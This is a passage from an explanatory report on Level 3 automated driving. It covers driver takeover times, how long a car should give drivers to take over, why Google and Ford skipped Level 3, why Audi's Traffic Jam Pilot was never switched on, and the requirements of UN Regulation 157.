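| 2.72 s (average in Zhang and colleagues) | 45 m | 72 m | 98 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
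| 25.7 s (slowest Southampton takeover) | 428 m | 678 m | 928 m |
| 40 s (steady steering in Merat and colleagues) | 667 m | 1,056 m | 1,444 m |

The following estimate of how many drivers would need more than ten seconds illustrates the method and is not a safety figure. It uses simulator results from *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017). The number of drivers, their ages and the range of times match those in the Southampton experiment. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds, and the middle half of the times spanned 1.63 seconds.

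Eriksson and colleagues treat takeover times as log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The times themselves are therefore skewed to the right, with a long tail of slow takeovers.

1. In a log-normal distribution, the quartiles are the median multiplied by e^(0.674σ) and e^(−0.674σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Setting 4.56 × (e^(0.674σ) − e^(−0.674σ)) equal to 1.63 gives σ ≈ 0.264.
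2. Ten seconds then lies (ln 10 − ln 4.56) ÷ 0.264 ≈ 2.98 standard deviations above the median.
3. The bell curve has about 0.14 per cent of its area beyond that point, or one takeover in 700.

Even rare slow takeovers add up across a fleet. If 10,000 drivers each took over twice a day, about 29 takeovers a day would last more than ten seconds, and each of those could end with a car stopping in a motorway lane.

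The true share is almost certainly higher, because the real distribution has a much heavier tail than the fitted curve. Under that curve, a takeover as slow as 25.75 seconds should happen about once in 40 billion, but Eriksson and colleagues recorded one among perhaps a few hundred. They also took the median of each driver's times before comparing groups, so the published spread may understate how much single takeovers vary.

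Doubling σ while keeping the same median raises the share of takeovers longer than ten seconds from 0.14 per cent to about 7 per cent, or nearly 1,400 a day in the imaginary fleet. The answer depends mostly on the slowest responses, and an experiment with 26 people will contain few of those.

Eriksson and colleagues advise designers to cover the 5th to the 95th percentile of users, as is common when fitting products to human bodies. On the fitted curve, the 95th percentile is about seven seconds. Leaving out users at the extremes is a reasonable compromise for a car seat, but a seven-second time budget would leave 1,000 takeovers a day unfinished in the fleet above.

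### When a quick response is a bad one

Short takeover times tend to occur in dangerous situations, because danger makes people hurry. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered violently. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' notice responded after 2.1 seconds on average, and drivers given seven seconds responded after 2.9. The faster response does not mean that five seconds' notice is better than seven.

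A better test would also measure what drivers do after the first input. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of this in the literature, including sideways acceleration, distance from a collision, heart rate and how the driver felt, but no agreed standard. They warn that the choice of indicator can reverse a conclusion. A driver who brakes abruptly, for example, does well if researchers score the takeover by distance from a collision but badly if they score it by smoothness.

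Alerts that indicate where the danger is did not shorten takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. They could still help drivers steer the right way, but takeover time does not measure that.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage hazards without hurting anyone, but drivers in them know they are safe and may see less reason to hurry. Average takeover times did not differ reliably between more and less realistic simulators, which is weak evidence that the results apply to real cars.

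Eriksson and colleagues compared their 26 simulator drivers with 12 people in a Tesla on English motorways. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest takeover on the road took 15.41 seconds, so long delays also occur outside simulators.

The Tesla drivers also had other advantages. They had extra training and experience with driver assistance, and they switched modes with the car's normal controls, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. Above all, they were using a Level 2 system. The researchers reminded them that they were responsible throughout, and a safety driver sat beside them. The result shows that drivers supervising the car on a real road respond quickly, but a driver watching a film might not.

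Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, and conclude that simulators are valid for comparing conditions even if the exact times differ. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists will nearly always rise together. The correlation shows that the distributions have similar shapes, not that a person who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road.

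Reports from companies' own road tests give even shorter times. Eriksson and colleagues cite figures showing that Google's professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average over 272 events. But a test driver's job is to watch for trouble, so this average reflects about the best supervision possible and is not a guide to how quickly Level 3 customers would take over.

Other simulator studies support Louw's finding that people drive worse just after using automation, reporting later responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres. Longer periods of automation seem to make these effects worse. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied them on a test track because nobody knew how far they carry over to real driving. Simulators are generally a fair guide to what slows drivers down, but they don't reliably show exactly how many seconds drivers need.

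### How much notice should the car give?

The experiments that Liang and colleagues review support giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but in one early experiment they still had a poor grasp of the situation after that long. A later analysis concluded that seven seconds would not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

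In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list as examples, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested or a longer one. Testing four and seven seconds and finding that seven works better doesn't show that seven is enough.

Liang and colleagues propose that a longer time budget helps only up to a point. As the budget grows, takeovers first become safer and more comfortable, but eventually extra time no longer makes them safer, and the overall result slowly declines. A driver who gets a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, and she may learn from generous notice that requests can wait.

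This curve is a hypothesis drawn from many studies, and its downward half is less certain. Liang and colleagues describe a decline mostly in efficiency and the driver's experience, while safety stays high. In one study, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. There is therefore a much stronger case against giving drivers three seconds than against giving them thirty.

Because drivers differ so much, Liang and colleagues would rather have the car adjust its warning time to each one. The car would predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer, the part of the time budget left after the driver's first input. In the experiments they list, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) tested the idea and found that buffers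 of about five to six seconds gave the best safety and comfort, though the approach still needs validation in real driving.

The car could use the position of the driver's hands, the direction of her gaze, and the surrounding traffic to predict how long she needs to take back control. It would warn her earlier if she were holding a tablet in dense traffic. A wrong prediction could lead to a lawsuit. If she crashes after a short warning, she can blame the car's design. If the warning was long, the manufacturer can argue that she was negligent.

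Even an adaptive budget is limited by the range of the car's sensors. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead has about four seconds before reaching it, however long it predicts the driver will need.

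## Why did Google and Ford decide to skip Level 3?

Google and Ford both said they skipped Level 3 mainly because people at the wheel of their test cars stopped paying attention. Google saw this when it lent cars to its employees, and Ford saw it in its test engineers. Both companies then aimed for cars that would need no human driver. Ford has since changed its mind and plans to offer a Level 3 system in 2028.

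### Google's commuters

*Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (Waymo, 2015) describes a trial run by Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. By autumn 2012 the software was good enough that the team wanted people outside the project to try it. Google employees volunteered to use Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They drove to the motorway and merged manually, then settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they should pay attention constantly, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they would be on camera.

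The volunteers all said that their commute had become less stressful and tiring. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But the cameras showed people not paying attention. One man, travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h), turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Google concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then struggle to "dip in and out of the task of driving". The team considered features to keep drivers engaged but doubted that a driver who took back control would understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision. It also cited research on slow takeovers, including the NHTSA study's 17-second figure, but did not mention that the drivers in that study had a 20-second countdown.

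Google also wanted to help people who cannot drive, a reason that would have applied even if commuters had always watched the road. A Level 3 car needs a qualified driver on board, so a blind person could not travel alone in one.

John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, later gave a more dramatic account. In October 2017 he showed journalists videos from the trial, which Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) describes. "What we found was pretty scary," he said. At the Frankfurt motor show in 2019, he said that Google had called the system "AutoPilot" and had warned testers they would lose it if they broke the rules, according to Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* adds that testers could take their hands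 off the wheel and that the project lasted only a few weeks.

| Account | Date of the trial | Speed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2015 | From autumn 2012 | 65 mph (105 km/h) | Searched the back seat for a laptop |
| Krafcik, October 2017 | 2013 | Up to 56 mph (90 km/h) | Napped, put on make-up, used phones |
| Krafcik, 2019 | 2013 | About 55 mph (89 km/h) | Fell asleep, texted, put on make-up, used a laptop |

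The dates are compatible if the trial began late in 2012 and ran into 2013, or if Google lent the cars out more than once. The speeds probably come from different incidents, the higher one from the man looking for his laptop and the lower ones from the sleeper.

Google had published its own account by 2 November 2015, when Fortune (2015) covered it as part of Google's monthly report for October, although the account's web address suggests December 2016.

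The accounts also differ on why Google changed course. The 2015 version does not mention anyone falling asleep. It attributes the decision to the tests as a whole and to the wish to serve non-drivers. In Krafcik's versions, Google ended the project because one employee fell asleep, and in 2017 he said that this took only a couple of days. There is little reason to doubt that the employee fell asleep, but Krafcik had not yet joined the company when it happened. The 2015 account is closer in time to the events and probably a better guide to Google's reasons.

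### Ford's engineers

In February 2017 Bloomberg reported that Ford engineers were dozing off while monitoring self-driving test cars. According to Carrier Management's reprint of the article, Ford had tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels. It had also put a second engineer in the car to watch the first. "It's human nature that you start trusting the vehicle more and more," said Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development. Ford responded by deciding to remove the steering wheel and pedals from the driverless cars it planned for 2021. These would be available only to ride-hailing and ride-sharing fleets, according to Brzozowski in *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*.

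Ford told the website Autoblog that reports of engineers falling asleep during tests were "inaccurate". An editor's note in Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* reports the denial and adds that Ford did not comment on the bells and buzzers.

Nair's quoted words fit either version. He said trained engineers came to feel that they didn't need to pay attention, but it was the reporter who wrote that they dozed. Nair may have mentioned sleep in remarks Bloomberg didn't quote, or the reporter may have overstated a remark about attention. The episode is therefore poor evidence that trained engineers fall asleep in automated cars.

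Ford largely conceded that drivers stop paying attention. Its statement said that high levels of automation without full autonomy "could provide a false sense of security", and that drivers would then find it hard to regain full awareness and control. ITS International reports that Ford also confirmed it would not offer Level 3 vehicles. It was pursuing Level 4 to take the driver out of the driving process altogether "in defined areas".

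Ford had a commercial objection too. It had tested sensors that tracked drivers' faces and eyes to judge whether they were ready to take over, but the drivers found the constant reminders unpleasant. Nair complained that the car was "actually yelling at you all the time". Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, thought owners would ask why they had paid extra for a system that still required them to stay alert.

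That complaint describes Level 2 better than Level 3, which lets the driver stop watching the road. It applies to Level 3 only if the car has to check on the driver, or hand back control, so often that she can't settle into anything else. The short activations in the later Drive Pilot study suggest this could well happen. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the supplier Mobileye and a supporter of Level 3, told Bloomberg that a takeover request every ten minutes would be annoying.

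### Does the evidence apply to Level 3?

Google's commuters and Ford's engineers were supposed to supervise the car, as Level 2 drivers do. The commuters broke the rules by looking at their phones, which at Level 3 is normal use and the main reason to buy the system. Jalopnik therefore treats Google's trial as a lesson about Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

Some of what Google and Ford saw also applies to Level 3. The commuters disengaged within weeks, even though they had signed a promise and knew about the cameras. A company designing a Level 3 car should therefore assume that the driver will be fully disengaged when the takeover request comes. Krafcik's explanation of the danger, that drivers "have lost contextual awareness", fits Level 3 at least as well as Level 2, since Level 3 allows drivers to stop watching the road.

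Drivers must not sleep at either level, but the L3Pilot simulator study later showed that Level 3 drivers fall asleep too. Ford's bells and buzzers, if Bloomberg described them correctly, give reason to doubt that prompts can keep drivers receptive.

But Google's published accounts don't describe how well the commuters responded to a takeover request. Krafcik said that after seeing the videos, the company judged it unsafe to ask drivers to take over at the sound of an alert. He described inattentive drivers, but not failed takeovers. To show that inattention made takeovers unsafe, Google needed evidence of how quickly and how well inattentive people take over. The NHTSA test-track study it cited gave mixed evidence, because the same drivers were far quicker when the alert was urgent.

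Google also asked its commuters to notice the system's mistakes unprompted, because the technology was at an early stage. A Level 3 car has to recognise for itself when it is reaching its limits. Google could not find out by filming drivers whether a car could do this reliably, because that depended on the engineering.

The trial was also informal. Google did not say how many people took part or how many of them misbehaved, and it did not compare them with people driving manually, who also use phones and put on make-up. The videos show that attentive, forewarned employees can lapse badly within weeks, but not how often this happens.

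Skipping Level 3 doesn't eliminate supervision either. A company developing a Level 4 car needs people to watch over the prototypes, the same job Ford's engineers found difficult. Matousek notes that backup drivers still sat behind the wheel during rides in Waymo's commercial service in 2019. A company can train its test drivers, limit their shifts and put a second person in the car, but a carmaker can't do any of this with its customers. The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows that the risk remains.

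Google and Ford therefore had good reason not to sell a system that depended on constant supervision, and reasonable grounds for caution about handovers at motorway speed. But they had not shown that a driver in a slow traffic jam would fail to respond to a clear signal with ten seconds' notice.

### The carmakers that disagreed

BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi planned to introduce Level 3 cars from 2018 that would give drivers as little as ten seconds to take over, according to the Bloomberg report. Audi's handover would be easier than one at full motorway speed, because its system would work only up to 35 mph (56 km/h) and would stop the car in its lane if the driver didn't respond. In ten seconds, a car covers about 156 metres at 35 mph, compared with 291 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h), the car's speed during Google's laptop search.

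Ford and Google disputed that a person who had been reading email could serve as a backup driver. Supporters of Level 3 assumed such a person could when they argued that automated cars still needed a human backup in complex situations, which was a fair description of the technology in 2017.

They also argued that customers needed to get used to automation gradually. Scott Keogh, president of Audi of America, said "We like the levels" because they help consumers understand the technology and build trust in it. Google worried that people trusted the car too quickly. Both could be right, since a buyer may be wary of the system at first but become complacent after two weeks of commuting without a problem.

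Honda and Nissan planned to give the driver 30 seconds' notice to take over and have the car pull over if the driver didn't respond. Shashua thought this would even let the driver sleep, because "waking up for 30 seconds is quite a long time". Under J3016, a car in which the driver could safely sleep would be Level 4.

Volvo sided with Google and Ford. Its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that a distracted driver needs two minutes or more to take over, which "really rules out Level 3". The Southampton and Leeds takeover experiments don't support a figure that high. His stronger argument was that Level 3 would leave it unclear whether the driver or the manufacturer was to blame for a crash. Volvo had promised to accept responsibility for crashes of its self-driving cars.

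Krafcik was more tentative than his later speeches suggest. "Level 3 may turn out to be a myth," he told Bloomberg, and "perhaps it's just not worth doing". Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told a congressional hearing the same week that there was some evidence that Level 3 might increase crashes, but not enough to prohibit it. Her position best fitted the evidence, since the first Level 3 cars were still a year away.

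### What Waymo and Ford did next

Waymo kept to its decision to skip Level 3 and now runs a large driverless taxi service. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). On 14 October, Waymo opened it to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, as the company announced in *From the road* (2026). Later that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

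Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's figures, which Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This was its highest monthly total in the state. Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

So a company can reach Level 4 without selling Level 3 first, but it took Waymo years and led to a different product. The car its volunteers used in 2012 took over the dull part of a motorway commute. Waymo now sells taxi rides within set areas, and its service is least settled on motorways, given the ban in California and the nationwide pause reported in 2026.

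Ford held to its plan for several years. *Why Ford Won't Rush An Autonomous Car To Market* (Bentley, 2017) reported that in December 2017 the company still intended to skip semi-autonomous systems, including supervised ones like Tesla's Autopilot. That April, Ford's research chief had said the company would have a car that could drive itself in nearly all conditions by 2021, although customers would have to wait another five to ten years for it.

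In 2021, Ford launched BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road, which Ford's own engineers had struggled to do. Ford told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The price is really the point’*, that drivers have since covered more than a billion hands-free miles with it.

Ford planned to reach Level 4 through Argo AI, a start-up in which it had announced a $1 billion investment the same month as the Bloomberg report. Ford and its partner Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Argo had failed to find other investors and that Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Doug Field, Ford's technology chief, said that building a robotaxi for dense cities was "harder than putting a man on the moon".

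Ford moved the money to Level 3 and to "Level 2+", an informal industry name for the more capable Level 2 systems. In Equibles' transcript *Ford Motor Co Q3 FY2022 Earnings Call* (2022), chief executive Jim Farley said that companies had put an estimated $100 billion or more into Level 4 without finding a profitable business at scale. He said that letting customers travel with "their eyes off the road" would give them back time and had become "mission-critical". He attributed the change to profit margins on software, customers' enthusiasm for BlueCruise, the difficulty of raising money for Level 4 and growing confidence in Ford's engineers.

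Apart from Ford's confidence in its engineers, these are business reasons, and they don't answer the objection Ford raised in 2017. Level 4 had turned out slower and more expensive than Ford expected, which made Level 3 more attractive but did not make drivers any better at regaining awareness.

In January 2026, Ford set a date for its return to Level 3, saying that "L3 eyes-off driving" would be ready for the road in 2028 on the platform of a new low-cost electric pickup (Ford, 2026). According to Reuters' *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026), the system will work on certain highways, use lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and cost extra. General Motors has also announced an eyes-off system for 2028.

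Ford expects drivers to use their eyes-off-road time for entertainment or videoconferences, according to TTNews' *Ford Hints at Robotaxis With Plans for Eyes-Off-Road Tech* (2026). Ford's January announcement covers cost and hardware but not how a driver in the middle of a meeting will take back control. Better sensors could warn the driver of some hazards earlier, but she would still have to work out what the traffic around her was doing.

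The pickup, called the Fathom, goes on sale in 2027 from $28,350. Its first system will be Level 2 on divided highways, with the driver responsible at all times, according to Perez in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving*. Latitude AI, a Ford subsidiary that took on staff from Argo, developed it. Ford still plans the Level 3 version for 2028, according to *福特2.8万电动皮卡自研AI驾驶系统 成本降30%普及高端辅助* (2026), a 3 December report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

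Sammy Omari, who runs Latitude AI, told Lichtenberg that automation should be introduced one step at a time because the average buyer of a Ford truck is 55. Audi had made much the same argument in 2017, when Ford was planning to skip Level 3.

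## Why was Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot never switched on?

Audi never had approval to sell Traffic Jam Pilot, the Level 3 system it announced for its A8 saloon in 2017. When it abandoned the system in April 2020, it said that no approval procedure existed and that the A8 was too far into its model life. Both reasons are fairly convincing, although Audi could have applied for an exemption and apparently never did. Audi also said that cost and expected demand played a part. There is much less evidence that concerns about liability or handing control back to the driver were decisive.

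### What Audi announced

Audi unveiled the new A8 in Barcelona on 11 July 2017 as the first production car developed for "highly automated driving", the German term for Level 3 (Audi, 2017). Traffic Jam Pilot would drive the car in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h, on roads where a physical barrier separates the carriageways. After pressing a button marked "AI", the driver could take her hands off the wheel and, if national law allowed it, watch television on the car's screen.

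The A8 had radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors, and Audi was the first carmaker to add a lidar. According to SlashGear's *2019 Audi A8 Level 3 Autonomy First-Drive*, the lidar could detect objects up to 80 metres ahead. At 60 km/h a car covers that distance in under five seconds, but Audi planned to give drivers ten seconds to take over. The car would have had to handle any obstacle it first detected at that range by itself. To guard against software faults, Audi had two teams write the main and backup programs without sharing code.

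According to the trade site Just Auto, a camera would track the driver's head and eyes, and the system would prompt her to take over if her eyes stayed closed for long. If she ignored the prompt, the car would tug at her seat belt, jolt the brakes and finally stop in its lane.

Audi gave journalists rides in heavy traffic around Düsseldorf that September. Taylor (2017), in *Audi's autonomous driving future*, was impressed that the car kept to the left of its lane to leave room for emergency vehicles. But the system disengaged frequently, partly because it could not interpret a road where traffic beyond the crash barrier was moving in the same direction. Audi said the car hands back control whenever it is at all uncertain. This design is cautious, but it makes the driver take over more often.

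Audi planned to introduce the system country by country as the law allowed, and hoped to offer it worldwide by 2019, according to TechRadar's *Look, no hands! New Audi A8 lets you sit back and relax*. Until then it would sell the A8 with most of the Level 3 hardware but without some key parts, including the camera that watches the driver. Audi didn't want customers to pay for equipment they could not use, Taylor reported. So Audi could not later have activated Level 3 in the first buyers' cars with a software update alone.

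### Permission to look away and permission to sell

Traffic law must allow the driver of a Level 3 car to stop watching the road, and the manufacturer separately needs type approval to sell the function. An authority grants type approval after checking a vehicle model against technical rules, and the manufacturer can then sell cars of that model without having each one examined.

Germany gave the first permission in time for the A8. Its parliament, the Bundestag, passed an amendment to the Road Traffic Act on 30 March 2017, according to the reinsurer Gen Re. The amendment took effect on 21 June, less than three weeks before Audi's launch, according to a Bundestag research paper. It allows a driver using a Level 3 function to turn away from the traffic and the controls. She is still legally the driver, and must stay receptive enough to take over without delay when the system prompts her or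 when it can obviously no longer be used as intended.

The same amendment made this right depend on the second permission. According to the German government's evaluation of the amendment, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the right applies only if the function complies with international technical rules in force in Germany or has an exemption under EU approval law. So although German drivers gained the right to look away in June 2017, they could not use it in any car on sale.

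The change in German traffic law did not allow Audi to sell the function to customers. TechRadar's reporter, who rode beside an Audi engineer watching a quiz show, nevertheless wrote that the system was "perfectly legal" after the change.

Germany could not write the missing technical rules by itself, because the EU regulates the approval of cars and leaves member states no room for their own requirements. The EU in turn relies heavily on regulations that a United Nations forum draws up in Geneva. The German amendment requires only that the car give the driver "sufficient" time to take over, but an approval authority would need a requirement it could test.

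The existing UN rule on steering, Regulation 79, prohibited continuous automated steering above 10 km/h. The German federal government explains that deleting the ban would have allowed many kinds of automatic steering with no safety requirements. Regulators first wrote requirements for driver-supervised steering assistance, then turned to Level 3.

### Almost three years of waiting

| Date | Event |
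|---|---|
| 21 June 2017 | German traffic law begins to allow Level 3 drivers to look away |
| 11 July 2017 | Audi unveils the A8 with Traffic Jam Pilot |
| September 2017 | Audi says it will probably seek an EU exemption |
| November 2018 | The European Commission has guidelines for exempting automated vehicles |
| March 2020 | A UN expert group puts forward a draft rule for Level 3 on motorways |
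| 28 April 2020 | News breaks that Audi has given up Level 3 in this A8 |
| 24 June 2020 | The UN forum adopts the rule, Regulation 157 |
| 22 January 2021 | Regulation 157 takes effect |

Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, Audi's head of technical development, announced the decision to give up on Level 3 for the A8 in an interview for Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020). He said the A8 had "already gone through a substantial part of its model life cycle". Audi planned to release a facelifted version in 2021 and did not think it could make the system comply in time.

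The UN forum adopted its rule only eight weeks later. The rule covered almost exactly what Audi had designed, a car that drives itself at up to 60 km/h on motorway-like roads with separated carriageways. With the draft already up for a vote, Audi must have known that a rule was close.

Still, Audi's timing argument was not necessarily a pretext. Audi had developed the system before the rule existed, so after the rule took effect in 2021, the company would have had to adapt the system, test it and obtain approval. It could then have sold the function only in the model's later years. Peter Mertens, Rothenpieler's predecessor, had complained in 2017 that Audi was engineering for "a moving target", according to Taylor. The timing explains why Audi stopped in 2020, but not why it had no approval by then.

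### The exemption that Audi did not use

Rothenpieler said this was because no carmaker could get a Level 3 function homologated (type-approved) for a mass-produced car "anywhere in the world".

According to the German government, EU law offered a way to approve automated driving the whole time, even before the Commission issued its guidelines. Authorities could approve new technology case by case if a member state supported the application before a committee of the other states. Audi knew about this route. Thorsten Leonhardt, its expert on automated-driving law, told Taylor in 2017 that Audi would "probably seek an exemption", and Mercedes had already obtained one for a lane-change assistant in its E-Class. In April 2021 the government reported that no manufacturer had used the route for a Level 3 system, and that it knew of no application to approve one in Germany.

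The government had an interest in showing that its law was not the obstacle. An exemption was also a poor substitute for ordinary approval, since authorities could limit it to a certain period or number of cars. If Rothenpieler meant that Audi had no regular way to get the system approved for unlimited sale in Europe, he was right. But "anywhere in the world" was too strong, because amendments allowing Level 3 cars on public roads in Japan took effect in April 2020, the month of his interview.

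Audi's reasons for not applying are uncertain. The government suggests that manufacturers were put off by the time and effort needed to develop the technology fully while regulators were still discussing the requirements. Audi gave a similar explanation in a written statement for Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020), saying that the interplay between its test findings and changing legal requirements had made the launch hard to plan.

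European approval was one obstacle, but Audi had also decided not to offer the system in the United States because of what Digital Trends summarised as "legal, infrastructure, and consumer issues".

### What a teardown can show about cost

In its written statement, Audi also mentioned development costs, the share of buyers likely to order the system, and demand in each country. It called automated driving "extremely complex and cost-intensive". This is good evidence that money influenced the decision, but Audi gave no figures.

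Two outside firms have estimated the cost of zFAS, the A8's central driver-assistance computer. Yoshida and Di Paolo Emilio's *Under the hood* reports that System Plus Consulting took the computer apart and valued it at about $290, with chips making up 60 per cent of that. IHS Markit put its manufacturing cost at $365.75, according to Electronics360's *Teardown* (2019).

Either amount is less than half a per cent of the A8's starting price of €90,600. The computer also supported parking assistance, active suspension and ordinary driver assistance, so Audi would have saved little of this money by dropping Traffic Jam Pilot.

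Electrek's *Audi gives up plan for hands-off autonomy for next A8* nevertheless blamed the cancellation partly on a "costly and unwieldy" combination of four processors. It also applied the 60 per cent figure to all of Traffic Jam Pilot, but System Plus had calculated it only for the computer. The teardown doesn't support the claim that expensive chips ended the project.

A more likely problem was the cost of developing and testing the system. The System Plus estimate leaves out software, and nobody can tell from a dismantled car how much engineering time the software took. Audi would have had to recover those costs from the few A8 buyers who ordered the function, in the few countries that allowed it, during what remained of the model's life. This explanation fits the factors in Audi's statement, but nobody outside the company can check the figures.

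### Doubts about liability and the handover

In 2017 Audi seemed relaxed about liability. Leonhardt said in CarAdvice's *Audi to take full responsibility in event of autonomous vehicle crash* that if the car crashed while driving itself as intended, the driver's insurer would compensate the victims and Audi would then repay the insurer. A data recorder would show whether the system had been on. But when SlashGear asked who would be responsible during the ten seconds between the takeover request and the driver's response, Audi said this still had to be defined.

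According to people close to Audi, some of its lawyers had warned executives by 2020 that customers might not service their cars properly, and that Audi would still be liable for a crash even if the system had been 99.9 per cent safe on delivery. *Audi A8 won’t bring Traffic Jam Pilot this generation* (2020) relays this account from Automotive News Europe.

This is a serious concern for a system that might stay on the road for 15 years, but there is only weak evidence that it influenced Audi's decision. The sources were anonymous and described a warning rather than the reason for the decision. Audi's later focus on Level 2, which leaves responsibility with the driver, could mean that the lawyers won the argument, but it could equally mean that Audi chose something it could get approved and sell.

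The handover explanation is even more speculative. Yoshida and Di Paolo Emilio write that Audi's plans "collided with a 'handoff problem'", but Audi did not give this as a reason. Traffic Jam Pilot's low speed also made it one of the easier cases for a handover. SlashGear's reviewer tried to ignore the warnings and found them more than enough to get his attention, although he knew they were coming and had nothing else to do.

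Rothenpieler admitted that "the euphoria in the auto industry around Level 3 has subsided substantially", but any of these difficulties could have caused that change in mood.

### Was the technology ready?

Other carmakers soon won approval for similar systems. Japan approved a Level 3 traffic-jam system from Honda, which planned to start selling it in March 2021. Germany later approved Level 3 systems from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. So there was no fundamental technical barrier to letting a car drive itself through a motorway traffic jam.

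Even so, Audi's own system might not have passed. Its rivals had several more years to work on the technology and could design for requirements that Audi had to guess at in 2017. The frequent dropouts near Düsseldorf suggest that Audi still had work to do. In *Sleeping while Driving into the Weekend?*, a later interview published by Audi, an expert named Klawitter called the technology itself the biggest challenge for highly automated driving, ahead of public trust and harmonised rules. But Klawitter was discussing future systems, so the interview is only indirect evidence about the A8.

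The lack of a UN rule is the best-documented cause, and it probably made the others worse. Without a rule, Audi could not know when its engineering was finished, and it had no sales to spread the cost over.

### Audi's return with Level 2

After April 2020, Audi focused on improving its Level 2 systems. Its first hands-free Level 2 system arrived in 2026 on the Q9, a large SUV that was due at US dealers in November, according to Nelson in *Audi's Full-Size SUV Was Worth The Wait*. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* reports that the system works on approved stretches of motorway in the United States, Canada and Germany, at up to 130 or 137 km/h depending on the country. It uses radar, a windscreen camera and satellite positioning, and the article mentions no lidar.

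The Q9 also has a camera pointed at the driver, but it checks that she is paying attention to the road, whereas the A8's would have checked that she was awake and able to take over. If she isn't paying attention, the car gives increasingly strong warnings and eventually stops if she doesn't respond. She can take her hands off the wheel at more than twice Traffic Jam Pilot's top speed, but she can't watch television, and Audi holds her responsible for the driving throughout.

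## What did regulators require, and what was Mercedes allowed to sell?

UN Regulation 157 required a Level 3 car to drive by itself on motorways, to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over in all but the worst failures, and to stop if the driver did not respond. Germany approved Drive Pilot under this rule, first at up to 60 km/h and, from December 2024, at up to 95 km/h. Nevada and California allowed it at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Other conditions largely confined Drive Pilot to daytime motorway traffic in good weather.

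### Permitted roads and speeds

Under the regulation, the function, called an "automated lane keeping system", may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, reproduced with its first supplement in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h and required the car to stay in its lane.

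Regulators then widened the rule in stages, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A June 2022 amendment extended the rule to goods vehicles. Another, in force from 4 January 2023, raised the top speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Japan, Canada and the United States had not supported early proposals to amend the rule, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs.

The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows a car to go faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre and its forward sensors have enough range. The required range is based on the distance the car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s², which is its speed squared divided by twice that deceleration.

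| Top speed | Required sensor range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Distance covered in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 361 m |

At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum range can stop for a stationary vehicle with only about half a second to spare. It cannot give the driver ten seconds' notice, so it has to deal with such obstacles itself. The ten seconds are useful for motorway exits, rain, well-signposted roadworks and faults that leave the car able to drive.

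### Emergency braking

The car must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For situations without a specific test, the benchmark is what a competent and careful human driver could do.

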